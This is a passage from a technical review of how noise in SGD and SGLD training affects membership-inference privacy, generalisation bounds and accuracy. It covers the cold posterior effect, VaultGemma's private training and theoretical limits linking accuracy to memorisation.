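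They also give a mathematical explanation for linear models that fit their training data perfectly. Such a model gives all members outputs of about the same large size, positive or negative depending on the label, while its outputs on non-members spread around zero. Penalising sharpness narrows that spread. If an attacker labels a record a member when its output is more than 2 away from zero, and non-members' outputs have a standard deviation of 1, the attacker mislabels 4.6% of non-members. If the standard deviation is 0.8, the attacker mislabels 1.2% and still identifies every member.

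Researchers often expect noise to help generalisation because it leads training to flat regions of the loss surface. These results suggest that flatness alone is no reason to expect better privacy.

### What mini-batch sampling already provides

Plain SGD cannot hide a record from an attacker who knows all the other records. A more realistic attacker does not know them, so the other records' gradients act as noise. Leemann, Pawelczyk and Kasneci (2023), in *Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy*, calculated how well this noise hides a record.

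Their attacker sees the average gradient of a batch of n records and wants to know whether a particular record, the target, is in the batch. The other records are random draws from a population whose gradients have mean m and covariance Σ. If n is large, the average is approximately normal, with a covariance of about Σ/n from the other records. Including the target shifts the average by about 1/n of the distance between the target's gradient and m.

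How visible the shift is depends on K, the squared length of the target's gradient after rescaling by the population's spread in each direction. A typical record has K close to d, the number of trained weights, and an unusual one can have a much larger K. For a typical record and a large batch, the separation after one step is approximately

μ ≈ √(d/n)

This is the same measure of separation as in the analysis of noise, so the best attack's AUC is Φ(μ/√2). With 650 weights and batches of 500, μ is 1.14 and the AUC is at most 0.79. With batches of 2,000, μ falls to 0.57 and the limit on the AUC to 0.66. A ResNet-18 with about 11 million weights and batches of 128 would have a μ of nearly 300, which is no protection. However, the normal approximation is unreliable for such small batches.

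Adding noise has the same effect in the formula as enlarging the batch. If each gradient has a length of at most C and the noise on the average gradient has standard deviation τ in every direction, the effective batch size is

n_eff = n + τ²n²/C²

For SGLD, τ² = 2/(ηβ). With the German Credit settings and gradients clipped at length 1, the noise raises the effective batch size from 32 to about 58 and lowers the separation of a step by about a quarter. With gradients clipped at length 10, the effective batch size rises only to 32.3.

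For large networks, this formula greatly understates the protection that noise can give. Leemann and colleagues note that the dependence on d in the noisy case comes from their broad method of proof. They also prove that any differential privacy guarantee also holds against their weaker attacker, so a user with clipped gradients can rely on whichever limit is lower.

In their main example, they trained only the last layer of a network on CIFAR-10, with 650 weights, after training the rest on CIFAR-100. They needed no added noise to guarantee any μ above 0.86, which limits an attacker to an accuracy of 67%. This guarantee covers attackers who see every averaged gradient, but it has other conditions:

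- The attacker knows the population but not the other training records, and cannot plant any records.
- The target comes from the same population, and its K does not exceed the value used in the calculation.
- Batches are large enough for the average gradient to be approximately normal.

The limit on K matters most for people with unusual data, whose gradients can stand out in any batch. Attacks on real gradients were weaker than the theory predicted, partly because the attacker had to estimate Σ.

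#### Randomness in the final weights

Hyland and Tople (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Intrinsic Privacy of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, studied an attacker who sees only the finished model and does not know the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the records. They trained roughly 10,000 to 26,000 models for each combination of dataset and model type, changing the seed, one record or both. Changing the seed almost always moved the final weights further than changing a record.

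They then treated SGD as if it added normal noise of equal strength to every weight. Dividing the largest change they observed from one record by the standard deviation across seeds gives a separation comparable with μ:

| Dataset | Separation, logistic regression | Separation, neural network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, planes and birds | 0.69 | 10.9 |
| MNIST, threes and fives | 0.69 | 10.8 |
| Adult census records | 0.33 | 13.5 |
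| Forest cover types | 0.18 | 6.0 |

The logistic regression figures would limit the attack AUC to between 0.55 and 0.69. The neural networks, which had only eight or ten hidden units, would have almost no protection. Hyland and Tople express the same results as privacy budgets of 1.25 to 4.22 for logistic regression and 43 to 87 for the neural networks. The formula they use is proved only for budgets below 1, so these values are descriptive and don't guarantee privacy.

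They also propose counting SGD's own randomness towards the required noise and adding only the rest. Because variances add, the reduction in added noise can be small. For logistic regression on Adult, a budget of 1 would require noise with a standard deviation of 0.230 per weight. SGD already provides 0.108, but the user would still have to add 0.203.

The calculation needs a secret seed and a similar public dataset on which to estimate both quantities. The largest change found in a sample of records may be smaller than the largest possible change. The calculation also assumes equal noise in every direction, which is doubtful because two runs can end far apart overall and still agree closely in the direction in which a particular record pushes the weights.

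### The shape of the noise

Mini-batch noise follows the covariance of the gradients, so it is strong in directions where the gradients vary widely between records and weak elsewhere. SGLD's injected noise is equally strong in all directions. *Optimizing Information-theoretical Generalization Bounds via Anisotropic Noise in SGLD* (2021) found that, in a network with 11,330 weights, the variance of the gradients in their most variable direction was about ten million times that in the 500th most variable.

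Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *The Anisotropic Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, argue that this shape helps SGD generalise. Let H be the matrix of curvatures of the loss at a minimum and Σ the covariance of the noise. Over a short time t, the noise raises the expected loss by about

(t/2) · Tr(HΣ)

where Tr, the trace, sums the diagonal entries of a matrix. The larger this quantity, the faster the noise drives the weights out of the minimum. Suppose a network has 1,000 directions, one with curvature 100 and the rest flat, and the noise has a total variance of 1. Spread equally, it gives a trace of 0.1. Concentrated in the curved direction, it gives 100. Near a minimum, SGD's noise tends to be strongest where the loss curves most, so it leaves sharp minima quickly and settles in flatter ones.

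One experiment trained a model on 1,200 images of clothing from FashionMNIST, 200 of them with random labels. Gradient descent without noise first reached 100% training accuracy, and training then continued from those weights with different kinds of noise. SGD and gradient descent with noise aligned with the curvature moved to flatter minima that generalised better. Gradient descent with noise of equal strength in all directions stayed in the original sharp minimum, even when the total strength of the noise matched SGD's. SGD also generalised better than gradient descent with equal-direction noise on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

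These experiments replaced mini-batch noise, whereas SGLD adds to it. In a similar test, *A Walk with SGD* found that adding noise of equal strength in every direction to full gradients worsened both training and generalisation, but it notes that earlier work had reported improvements from adding such noise to mini-batch noise. The noise in the FashionMNIST experiment was also weak. The best constant level Zhu and colleagues found corresponds to β/N of about 24,000 by their formula. Their results are a reason not to expect SGLD's noise to improve generalisation as SGD's does, but they do not show that adding it makes SGD worse.

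The 2021 paper on noise shape tested SGLD more directly. It compared standard SGLD with a version that had the same total noise variance but a noise covariance proportional to the square root of the gradient covariance. The second version had a smaller generalisation error at each noise level tested.

The noise shape that is best for generalisation may be poor for privacy. Suppose the noise has a total variance of 1 over two directions. Shaped noise has a standard deviation of 1.00 in the common direction and 0.01 in the rare one, while equal noise has 0.71 in both. A record's separation is the distance it moves the weights divided by the noise's standard deviation in that direction. A typical record that moves the weights by 0.1 in the common direction has a separation of 0.10 under shaped noise and 0.14 under equal noise. An unusual record that moves them by 0.1 in the rare direction has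 a separation of 10 under shaped noise, which exposes it completely, and 0.14 under equal noise. SGLD's noise therefore gives privacy protection that mini-batch noise of the same total strength does not, because it covers directions in which only a few records move the weights.

Noise can also favour flat minima through its timing. Orvieto, Kersting and colleagues (2022), in *Explicit Regularization in Overparametrized Models via Noise Injection*, add noise to the weights before calculating the gradient and then apply that gradient to the original weights. On average, this minimises the loss at nearby points, which for small noise is approximately

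L(w) + (σ²/2) · Tr(H)

The second term penalises curvature directly. Langevin dynamics adds its noise after computing the gradient, and that noise averages to zero at each step, so it adds no such penalty. In very wide networks, disturbing the weights before computing the gradient makes training unstable because too many weights change at once. Orvieto and colleagues solved this by disturbing one layer at a time. Networks trained this way generalised better than those trained with ordinary gradient descent.

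This method is equivalent to adding noise after each step and subtracting it at the next. *Anticorrelated Noise Injection for Improved Generalization* (2022) found that such noise led to flatter minima and better generalisation than independent noise, including on CIFAR-10. But it hides the training data less well, because less of the noise stays in the weights. On a flat stretch of the loss surface, 1,000 steps of independent noise with variance v leave the weights with a variance of 1,000v, compared with only v if each step subtracts the previous step's noise.

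## How much accuracy the noise costs

Langevin noise keeps pushing the weights away from the settings that fit the training data best. This hides individual records but can make the model less accurate. How much accuracy drops depends on how many weights the noise disturbs and how steeply the loss rises around its minimum, so a value of β/N that is harmless in one model can make another far less accurate.

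### An exact case: linear regression

Harel and colleagues calculated how much the noise reduces accuracy for linear regression with d independent inputs and more records than inputs. The target is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a random error with variance σ², and the loss is half the squared error.

The training loss is then bowl-shaped, and Langevin dynamics settles into a normal distribution around the bottom of the bowl. In a direction with curvature a, the noise gives the weights a variance of about 1/(βa). This raises the average loss by a/2 times the variance, or about 1/(2β), whatever the curvature. Across all d directions, the noise raises the training loss by about d/(2β).

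The expected loss on new data is approximately

σ²/2 + (d/2) · (σ²/N + 1/β) · N/(N − d − 1)

The first term is the best possible loss. In the bracket, σ²/N comes from estimating the weights from only N records, and 1/β comes from the noise. If σ² = 1, the two are equal at the posterior temperature (β/N = 1), so the noise doubles the excess over the best possible loss. At β/N = 0.1, the noise adds ten times as much loss as the shortage of data.

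With 400 records, 20 inputs and σ² = 1, training without noise gives a training loss of 0.475 and a test loss of 0.526. With SGLD at the posterior temperature (β = 400), they rise to about 0.500 and 0.553. The gap between them stays at about 0.05, so in this example the noise slightly reduces accuracy without reducing overfitting.

The proved limit on the gap does fall as the noise increases, because it depends on β/N. For 100,000 records, 20 inputs and an initial loss of 1.5, the figures are:

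| β/N | β | Loss added by the noise | Limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.0001 | 0.87 |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.27 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.03 |

At β/N = 0.01, the noise adds 2% to the best possible loss of 0.5, and the limit on the gap is informative. With only 400 records, no setting gives both a small increase in loss and an informative limit. At β/N = 0.1, the limit is 0.28, but by the formula the noise adds about 0.25 to the loss, which is half the best possible loss.

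More data would help, because the user could keep β fixed, which leaves the cost of the noise unchanged and lowers the limit.

### Neural networks at different noise levels

The linear formula can be badly wrong for neural networks. Harel and colleagues trained a network with about 366,000 weights on MNIST's 60,000 training images. At β/N = 0.03, β is 1,800 and the formula predicts that noise will add about 100 to the loss. An untrained network with two classes has a loss of only about 0.7. Yet the trained network classified almost 90% of the images correctly. Its loss must be nearly flat in most directions, or 60 epochs were too few for the noise to have its full effect.

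They ran SGLD at several noise levels on three image datasets, each with its classes split into two groups. The table gives training error, test error and, in brackets, the gap between them, all in percentage points. The noise levels for SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, are inferred from the bounds printed beside the results.

| β/N | MNIST | FashionMNIST | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ (no added noise) | 0.01 / 2.29 (2.28) | 2.48 / 6.75 (4.27) | – |
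| 2 | 0.92 / 2.62 (1.70) | 4.30 / 6.72 (2.42) | 0.85 / 3.71 (2.86) |
| 1 | 1.62 / 2.78 (1.16) | 5.25 / 6.75 (1.50) | 1.24 / 3.42 (2.18) |
| 0.7 | 2.02 / 2.84 (0.82) | 5.67 / 6.91 (1.24) | 1.46 / 3.63 (2.17) |
| 0.4 | 2.81 / 3.58 (0.77) | 6.35 / 7.22 (0.87) | 1.82 / 3.74 (1.92) |
| 0.15 | 4.97 / 4.94 (−0.03) | 7.65 / 8.03 (0.38) | 2.51 / 4.45 (1.94) |
| 0.03 | 10.74 / 11.61 (0.87) | 9.99 / 10.87 (0.88) | 4.41 / 6.70 (2.29) |
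| 0.01 | – | – | 7.46 / 10.33 (2.87) |

Noise at the posterior temperature had little effect on test accuracy. On FashionMNIST, the test error was the same as without noise, and the gap between training and test error shrank by almost two thirds because the training error rose. On MNIST, the noise added half a point to the test error. Wu and colleagues also found small effects, with test accuracy hardly changing on German Credit and falling by 0.6 points on IDC.

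Stronger noise increased test error more. At β/N = 0.15, test error was 2.7 points higher than without noise on MNIST and 1.3 points higher on FashionMNIST. At β/N = 0.03, where the noise was stronger, it was 9.3 points higher on MNIST and 4.1 points higher on FashionMNIST.

On SVHN, the gap also stopped shrinking at β/N = 0.4 and had grown by half at β/N = 0.01. MNIST showed the same reversal, but the paper prints its gap at β/N = 0.03 as negative, which contradicts the two errors beside it. The SVHN results have no such inconsistency. A proved upper bound on the gap can therefore keep falling while the gap itself grows.

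The dataset's size matters as well as β/N. The MNIST network of Harel and colleagues had a training error of 5% at β/N = 0.15, where β = 9,000. Maurer and colleagues used 8,000 MNIST images and had a training error of about 10% at β/N = 0.125, where β = 1,000. We would expect the higher error at the smaller β if accuracy depends on β itself, but the networks and loss functions also differed.

#### Sweeps with clipped gradients

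Besides their MNIST and HIV trial experiments, Ge and colleagues ran a simulation in which a network predicts a number from 20 inputs and no method can have a root-mean-square error (RMSE) below 1. All the runs in the table clipped gradients, so the comparisons don't measure any loss of accuracy from clipping.

| Task | N | Without noise | Weaker noise | Stronger noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, accuracy | 3,000 | 97.52% | 97.30% at β/N = 16 | 97.12% at β/N = 9.7 |
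| HIV trial, RMSE | 1,925 | 0.7491 | 0.7464 at β/N = 6.2 | 0.7466 at β/N = 3.8 |
| Simulation, RMSE | 3,000 | – | 1.838 at β/N = 3.3 | above 2.2 at β/N = 0.67 |
| Simulation, RMSE | 4,000 | – | 1.596 at β/N = 2.5 | above 2.2 at β/N = 0.5 |
| Simulation, RMSE | 5,000 | – | 1.500 at β/N = 2.0 | above 2.2 at β/N = 0.4 |

On the two real datasets, the noise had little effect, but it was weaker than at the posterior temperature. The improvement on the HIV data was only 0.4%, too small to count as evidence that noise helps. In the simulation, the stronger noise exceeded the level at the posterior temperature and raised the error substantially. With 5,000 records, the squared error above the minimum was 1.25 at β/N = 2 and more than 3.8 at β/N = 0.4.

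The linear formula underestimates how much the noise increases the error. The simulated network has 1,761 weights, so lowering β from 10,000 to 2,000 should add about 0.7 to the squared error, but with 5,000 records it added at least 2.6. Clipping may be partly responsible, because it limits the gradients that pull the weights back after the noise pushes them away, but does not limit the noise.

Ge and colleagues also estimated quantiles, such as the value that 20% of outcomes fall below. They tried six combinations of sample size and number of inputs, repeating each 100 times. Weak and moderate noise changed the error little and sometimes lowered it slightly. The strongest noise, at β = 2,000, raised the error in all six combinations.

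In these network experiments, the final predictions are averages over networks saved late in training. Averaging cancels some of the noise, so a single network could be less accurate. In one quantile experiment, however, a single sampled network had an error similar to the average's. Averaging does not weaken the formal privacy guarantee, which already holds against an attacker who sees the weights after every step.

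#### When noise improves accuracy

Noise can help when ordinary training gets stuck in a poor solution. Ge and colleagues tested this on a linear model with 1,200 records and 60 inputs, only four of which mattered. They used two penalties that favour models with few non-zero weights, LASSO and SCAD. LASSO penalises every weight in proportion to its size, which keeps the problem convex. SCAD stops increasing the penalty once a weight is large, which makes the problem non-convex, so training can get stuck.

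The four relevant weights had a true combined length of 10. With SCAD and no added noise, training stalled at a length of about 6. Moderate noise moved the weights out of this region and lowered the error on new data, which was lowest at β ≈ 3.3. LASSO had no poor local minimum to escape, and every level of added noise increased the error.

Values of β/N are only comparable between tasks whose losses are of similar size, because β multiplies the loss. The best SCAD setting corresponds to β/N ≈ 0.003, but the noise is less extreme than this low value implies. With all weights at zero, the loss here is about 14, roughly twenty times that of an untrained two-class classifier.

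Harel and colleagues found that noise also helped a neural network. They trained it on strings of 70 bits, where the label depended on whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even. With almost no noise (β of N² or more), the network overfitted. It generalised better when β/N was between about 1.5 and 12.

### What the same noise buys

Accuracy, the gap bound and the privacy guarantee start to change at different noise levels. In the experiments of Harel and colleagues, the bound is informative when it and the training error add up to less than 0.5, the error of a coin toss. On all three image datasets, the bound was informative at β/N = 0.4 but not at 0.7, where there was less noise. The noise at 0.4 added 1.3 points to the test error on MNIST and 0.5 points on FashionMNIST. Lowering the bound to about 0.1 required β/N = 0.03, which made the MNIST test error five times as high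 as without noise.

A privacy guarantee can require less noise if the dataset is large and the algorithm clips gradients. At a fixed β/N, the separation μ shrinks as the number of records grows, as long as the sum of the step sizes stays the same. If the MNIST run at β/N = 1 had used batches of 128 and clipped gradients at length 1, μ would be about 0.11 after 60 epochs by the formula of Ge and colleagues, so no attack could have an AUC above about 0.53. The gap bound is vacuous at this noise level.

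Noise weaker than at the posterior temperature can still give some protection. In Ge and colleagues' MNIST experiment at β/N = 16, a run of about 2,900 updates (62 epochs) with clipping at length 5 would have μ ≈ 1, which limits the attack AUC to 0.76. Longer runs would have a weaker guarantee. The noise lowered measured accuracy by 0.2 points.

These calculations leave out the effect of clipping, which can change accuracy more than the noise does. Ge and colleagues' clipped networks reached 97.5% accuracy on MNIST with a clipping length of 5, but Heller and Fetaya lost about 8 points of accuracy with a length of 0.2.

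### The cold posterior effect

Bayesian theory suggests that β/N = 1 is the best setting, because averaging predictions over the exact posterior gives the best expected predictions if the prior and the model are right. But Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) found in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* that deep networks predicted better with less noise, which they called the cold posterior effect.

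They describe the noise by a temperature T, where β/N = 1/T. Their temperature also sharpens the prior, so the balance between the data and the weight decay stays the same. They trained ResNet-20, a small image-recognition network, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 using Langevin dynamics with momentum. Each run lasted 1,500 epochs, and they averaged the predictions of 27 networks saved during the run.

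At β/N = 1, the posterior temperature, this average was less accurate than a single network trained with SGD, which scored 92.2%. Accuracy improved markedly once β/N exceeded 10. Even at β/N = 10,000, the averaged predictions were better than those at β/N = 1 and those of the single SGD network. For a network that classified film reviews, the best range was roughly β/N = 5 to 100.

The results show that noise at the posterior temperature can make a standard image classifier less accurate. They do not establish that one SGLD network at low noise would beat one SGD network, because the averages combine several networks, which usually improves predictions.

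Wenzel and colleagues found that the loss of accuracy was reversible. They trained a network with SGD, switched to Langevin dynamics for 500 epochs and then switched back, and the network regained its original accuracy. A user could recover accuracy the same way, but the final SGD steps would have no added noise and therefore no privacy guarantee, and they could reveal the training records again.

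#### Explanations

Wenzel and colleagues tested whether poor sampling caused the effect. On small networks with data generated from the prior, their method agreed closely with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slower but more accurate sampler, and β/N = 1 gave the best results. On CIFAR-10, changing the batch size did not remove the effect, so they ruled out mini-batch noise as the sole cause.

They then examined their standard normal prior and found that networks drawn at random from it assigned nearly all images to the same few classes, which is not a sensible assumption about image classifiers. Changing the prior's variance did not fix this. Larger networks also needed lower temperatures, as we would expect if the damage from noise grows with the number of weights.

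In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) attributed most of the cold posterior effect to data augmentation, which trains the network on shifted and mirrored copies of each image. Their HMC run on CIFAR-10 used no augmentation and needed as much computation as 60 million epochs of SGD. At β/N = 1, its averaged predictions were more accurate than those of SGD and of an average of 50 independently trained networks. The effect also disappeared when they turned off augmentation in Wenzel and colleagues' code.

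Augmentation makes β/N harder to interpret. If five versions of each image carry as much information as five separate images, the effective number of records is 5N, and the posterior temperature is β = 5N. Noise at β = N would then be five times too strong. This explains only part of the effect, which later work found can persist even when the Bayesian model accounts for augmentation properly.

On blurred or otherwise corrupted images, the HMC networks were less accurate than networks trained by SGLD, and at high levels of corruption they were less accurate than even a single SGD network. Lowering the temperature made the HMC networks more robust. Test accuracy on clean images can therefore understate how much the noise reduces accuracy on data unlike the training set.

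#### Where the question stands

Recent work attributes the cold posterior effect to several causes. In *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) compared seven approximate Bayesian methods on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. They used no data augmentation and still found the effect, so augmentation cannot be the only cause. The effect was strong for methods that approximate the posterior by independent normal distributions, and weak for methods that train several networks and push them apart. Switching between four simple priors made little difference.

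Cheng and colleagues did not test SGLD, but they cite earlier experiments in which heavier-tailed priors reduced the effect for samplers closer to SGLD, so the prior may matter more there. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, *Priors Matter* (2025) found a clear link between lower temperature and better performance. It also cites a proof that temperature does not affect predictions under certain conditions, including a large sample.

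Setting β/N = 1 lowered accuracy by half a point or less in Harel and colleagues' tests on MNIST and FashionMNIST, but substantially in Wenzel and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 with data augmentation. An SGLD user would therefore do well to measure the drop on their own network.

A mistake in an earlier paper adds to the doubts about the noise level in Wu and colleagues' experiments. Wenzel and colleagues report that the 2016 paper introducing pSGLD, one of the methods Wu and colleagues tested, used T = 1/√N because of an implementation mistake. The same mistake would give β/N = 20 on German Credit and about 200 on IDC, instead of 1, but there is no direct evidence that Wu and colleagues made it.

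### A large model trained with privacy

The most visible test of private training at scale is VaultGemma, a language model with one billion weights that Google released in 2025. Google trained it from scratch with differential privacy, using DP-SGD, which clips gradients, rather than SGLD. The privacy budget is at most 2, with δ of about 10⁻¹⁰, for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). The guarantee does not cover everything written by or about one person, since that could fill many sequences.

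In Google's technical report *VaultGemma* (2025), researchers gave the model 50 tokens from a training document, checked whether it produced the next 50, and detected no memorisation. But VaultGemma was much less accurate than Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size trained without differential privacy. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions on which guessing gives about 25%, VaultGemma scored 26.5% and Gemma 3 1B scored 38.3%. On TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge, VaultGemma scored 11.2% and Gemma 3 1B scored 39.8%.

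The two models differ in more than privacy, so the noise and clipping may not explain the whole gap in performance. Google says VaultGemma performs about as well overall as non-private models from about five years earlier. The large drop on TriviaQA makes sense, because a model must learn many facts from the few documents that mention them, and differential privacy limits how much it can learn from any one sequence.

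### Accuracy that requires memorisation

Some of this loss of accuracy is unavoidable for any method that limits memorisation. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2020) considers data made up of many small groups, such as rare breeds in a collection of dog photographs. Some groups appear only once in the training set. If nothing else in the data predicts such a group's label, the model can learn it only by memorising that record.

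Feldman proved that failing to fit these single examples raises the expected error by at least

τ × (the expected number of single examples the model gets wrong)

where τ is the expected share of the population belonging to a group that appeared exactly once. Suppose 10,000 of 50,000 training records are the only examples of their groups, and τ is 1/50,000. A model that gets half of them wrong has an error at least 10 points above the best achievable.

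A privacy guarantee limits this kind of fitting. Suppose a model trained without a certain record would label it correctly half the time. If the separation μ is 0.35, as in the German Credit calculation with clipping at length 1, training on the record can raise that chance to at most Φ(0.35), or 64%. The limit is the same whether the record is a useful rare case or a labelling mistake.

How much accuracy is lost depends on how common useful rare cases are. If most one-off examples are mistakes or oddities that will never recur, τ is tiny and ignoring them barely lowers accuracy. But on ImageNet, Feldman and Zhang found that many of the memorised photographs were useful. The extra errors are likely to affect people in small groups, so average test accuracy can hide them.

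Related limits apply to convex problems and don't depend on rare groups. Attias and colleagues (2024) proved in *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* that in some high-dimensional problems, every sufficiently accurate learner must retain a lot of information about its training records. They also constructed problems in which an attacker can identify a substantial share of those records from the learner's output.

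*On Traceability in ℓp Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Voitovych et al., 2025) shows that in the hardest problems with ordinary Euclidean distance, any data-efficient learner more accurate than the best differentially private algorithm must expose a constant fraction of its training set.

These results matter most when a model has many weights and little data. For a fixed privacy budget, privacy adds an error on the order of √d/N in the hardest convex problems, where d is the number of weights and N is the number of records. Limited data alone causes an error on the order of 1/√N. With 20 weights and 100,000 records, the error from privacy is negligible by comparison. With 299,306 weights and 3,000 records, as in Ge and colleagues' MNIST experiment, it would be about ten times the error from limited data. Yet the noise in that experiment lowered accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.4 points. Neural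 networks are not convex, and handwritten digits are far from the hardest possible data, so a worst-case bound can greatly overstate the loss of accuracy on an ordinary task.
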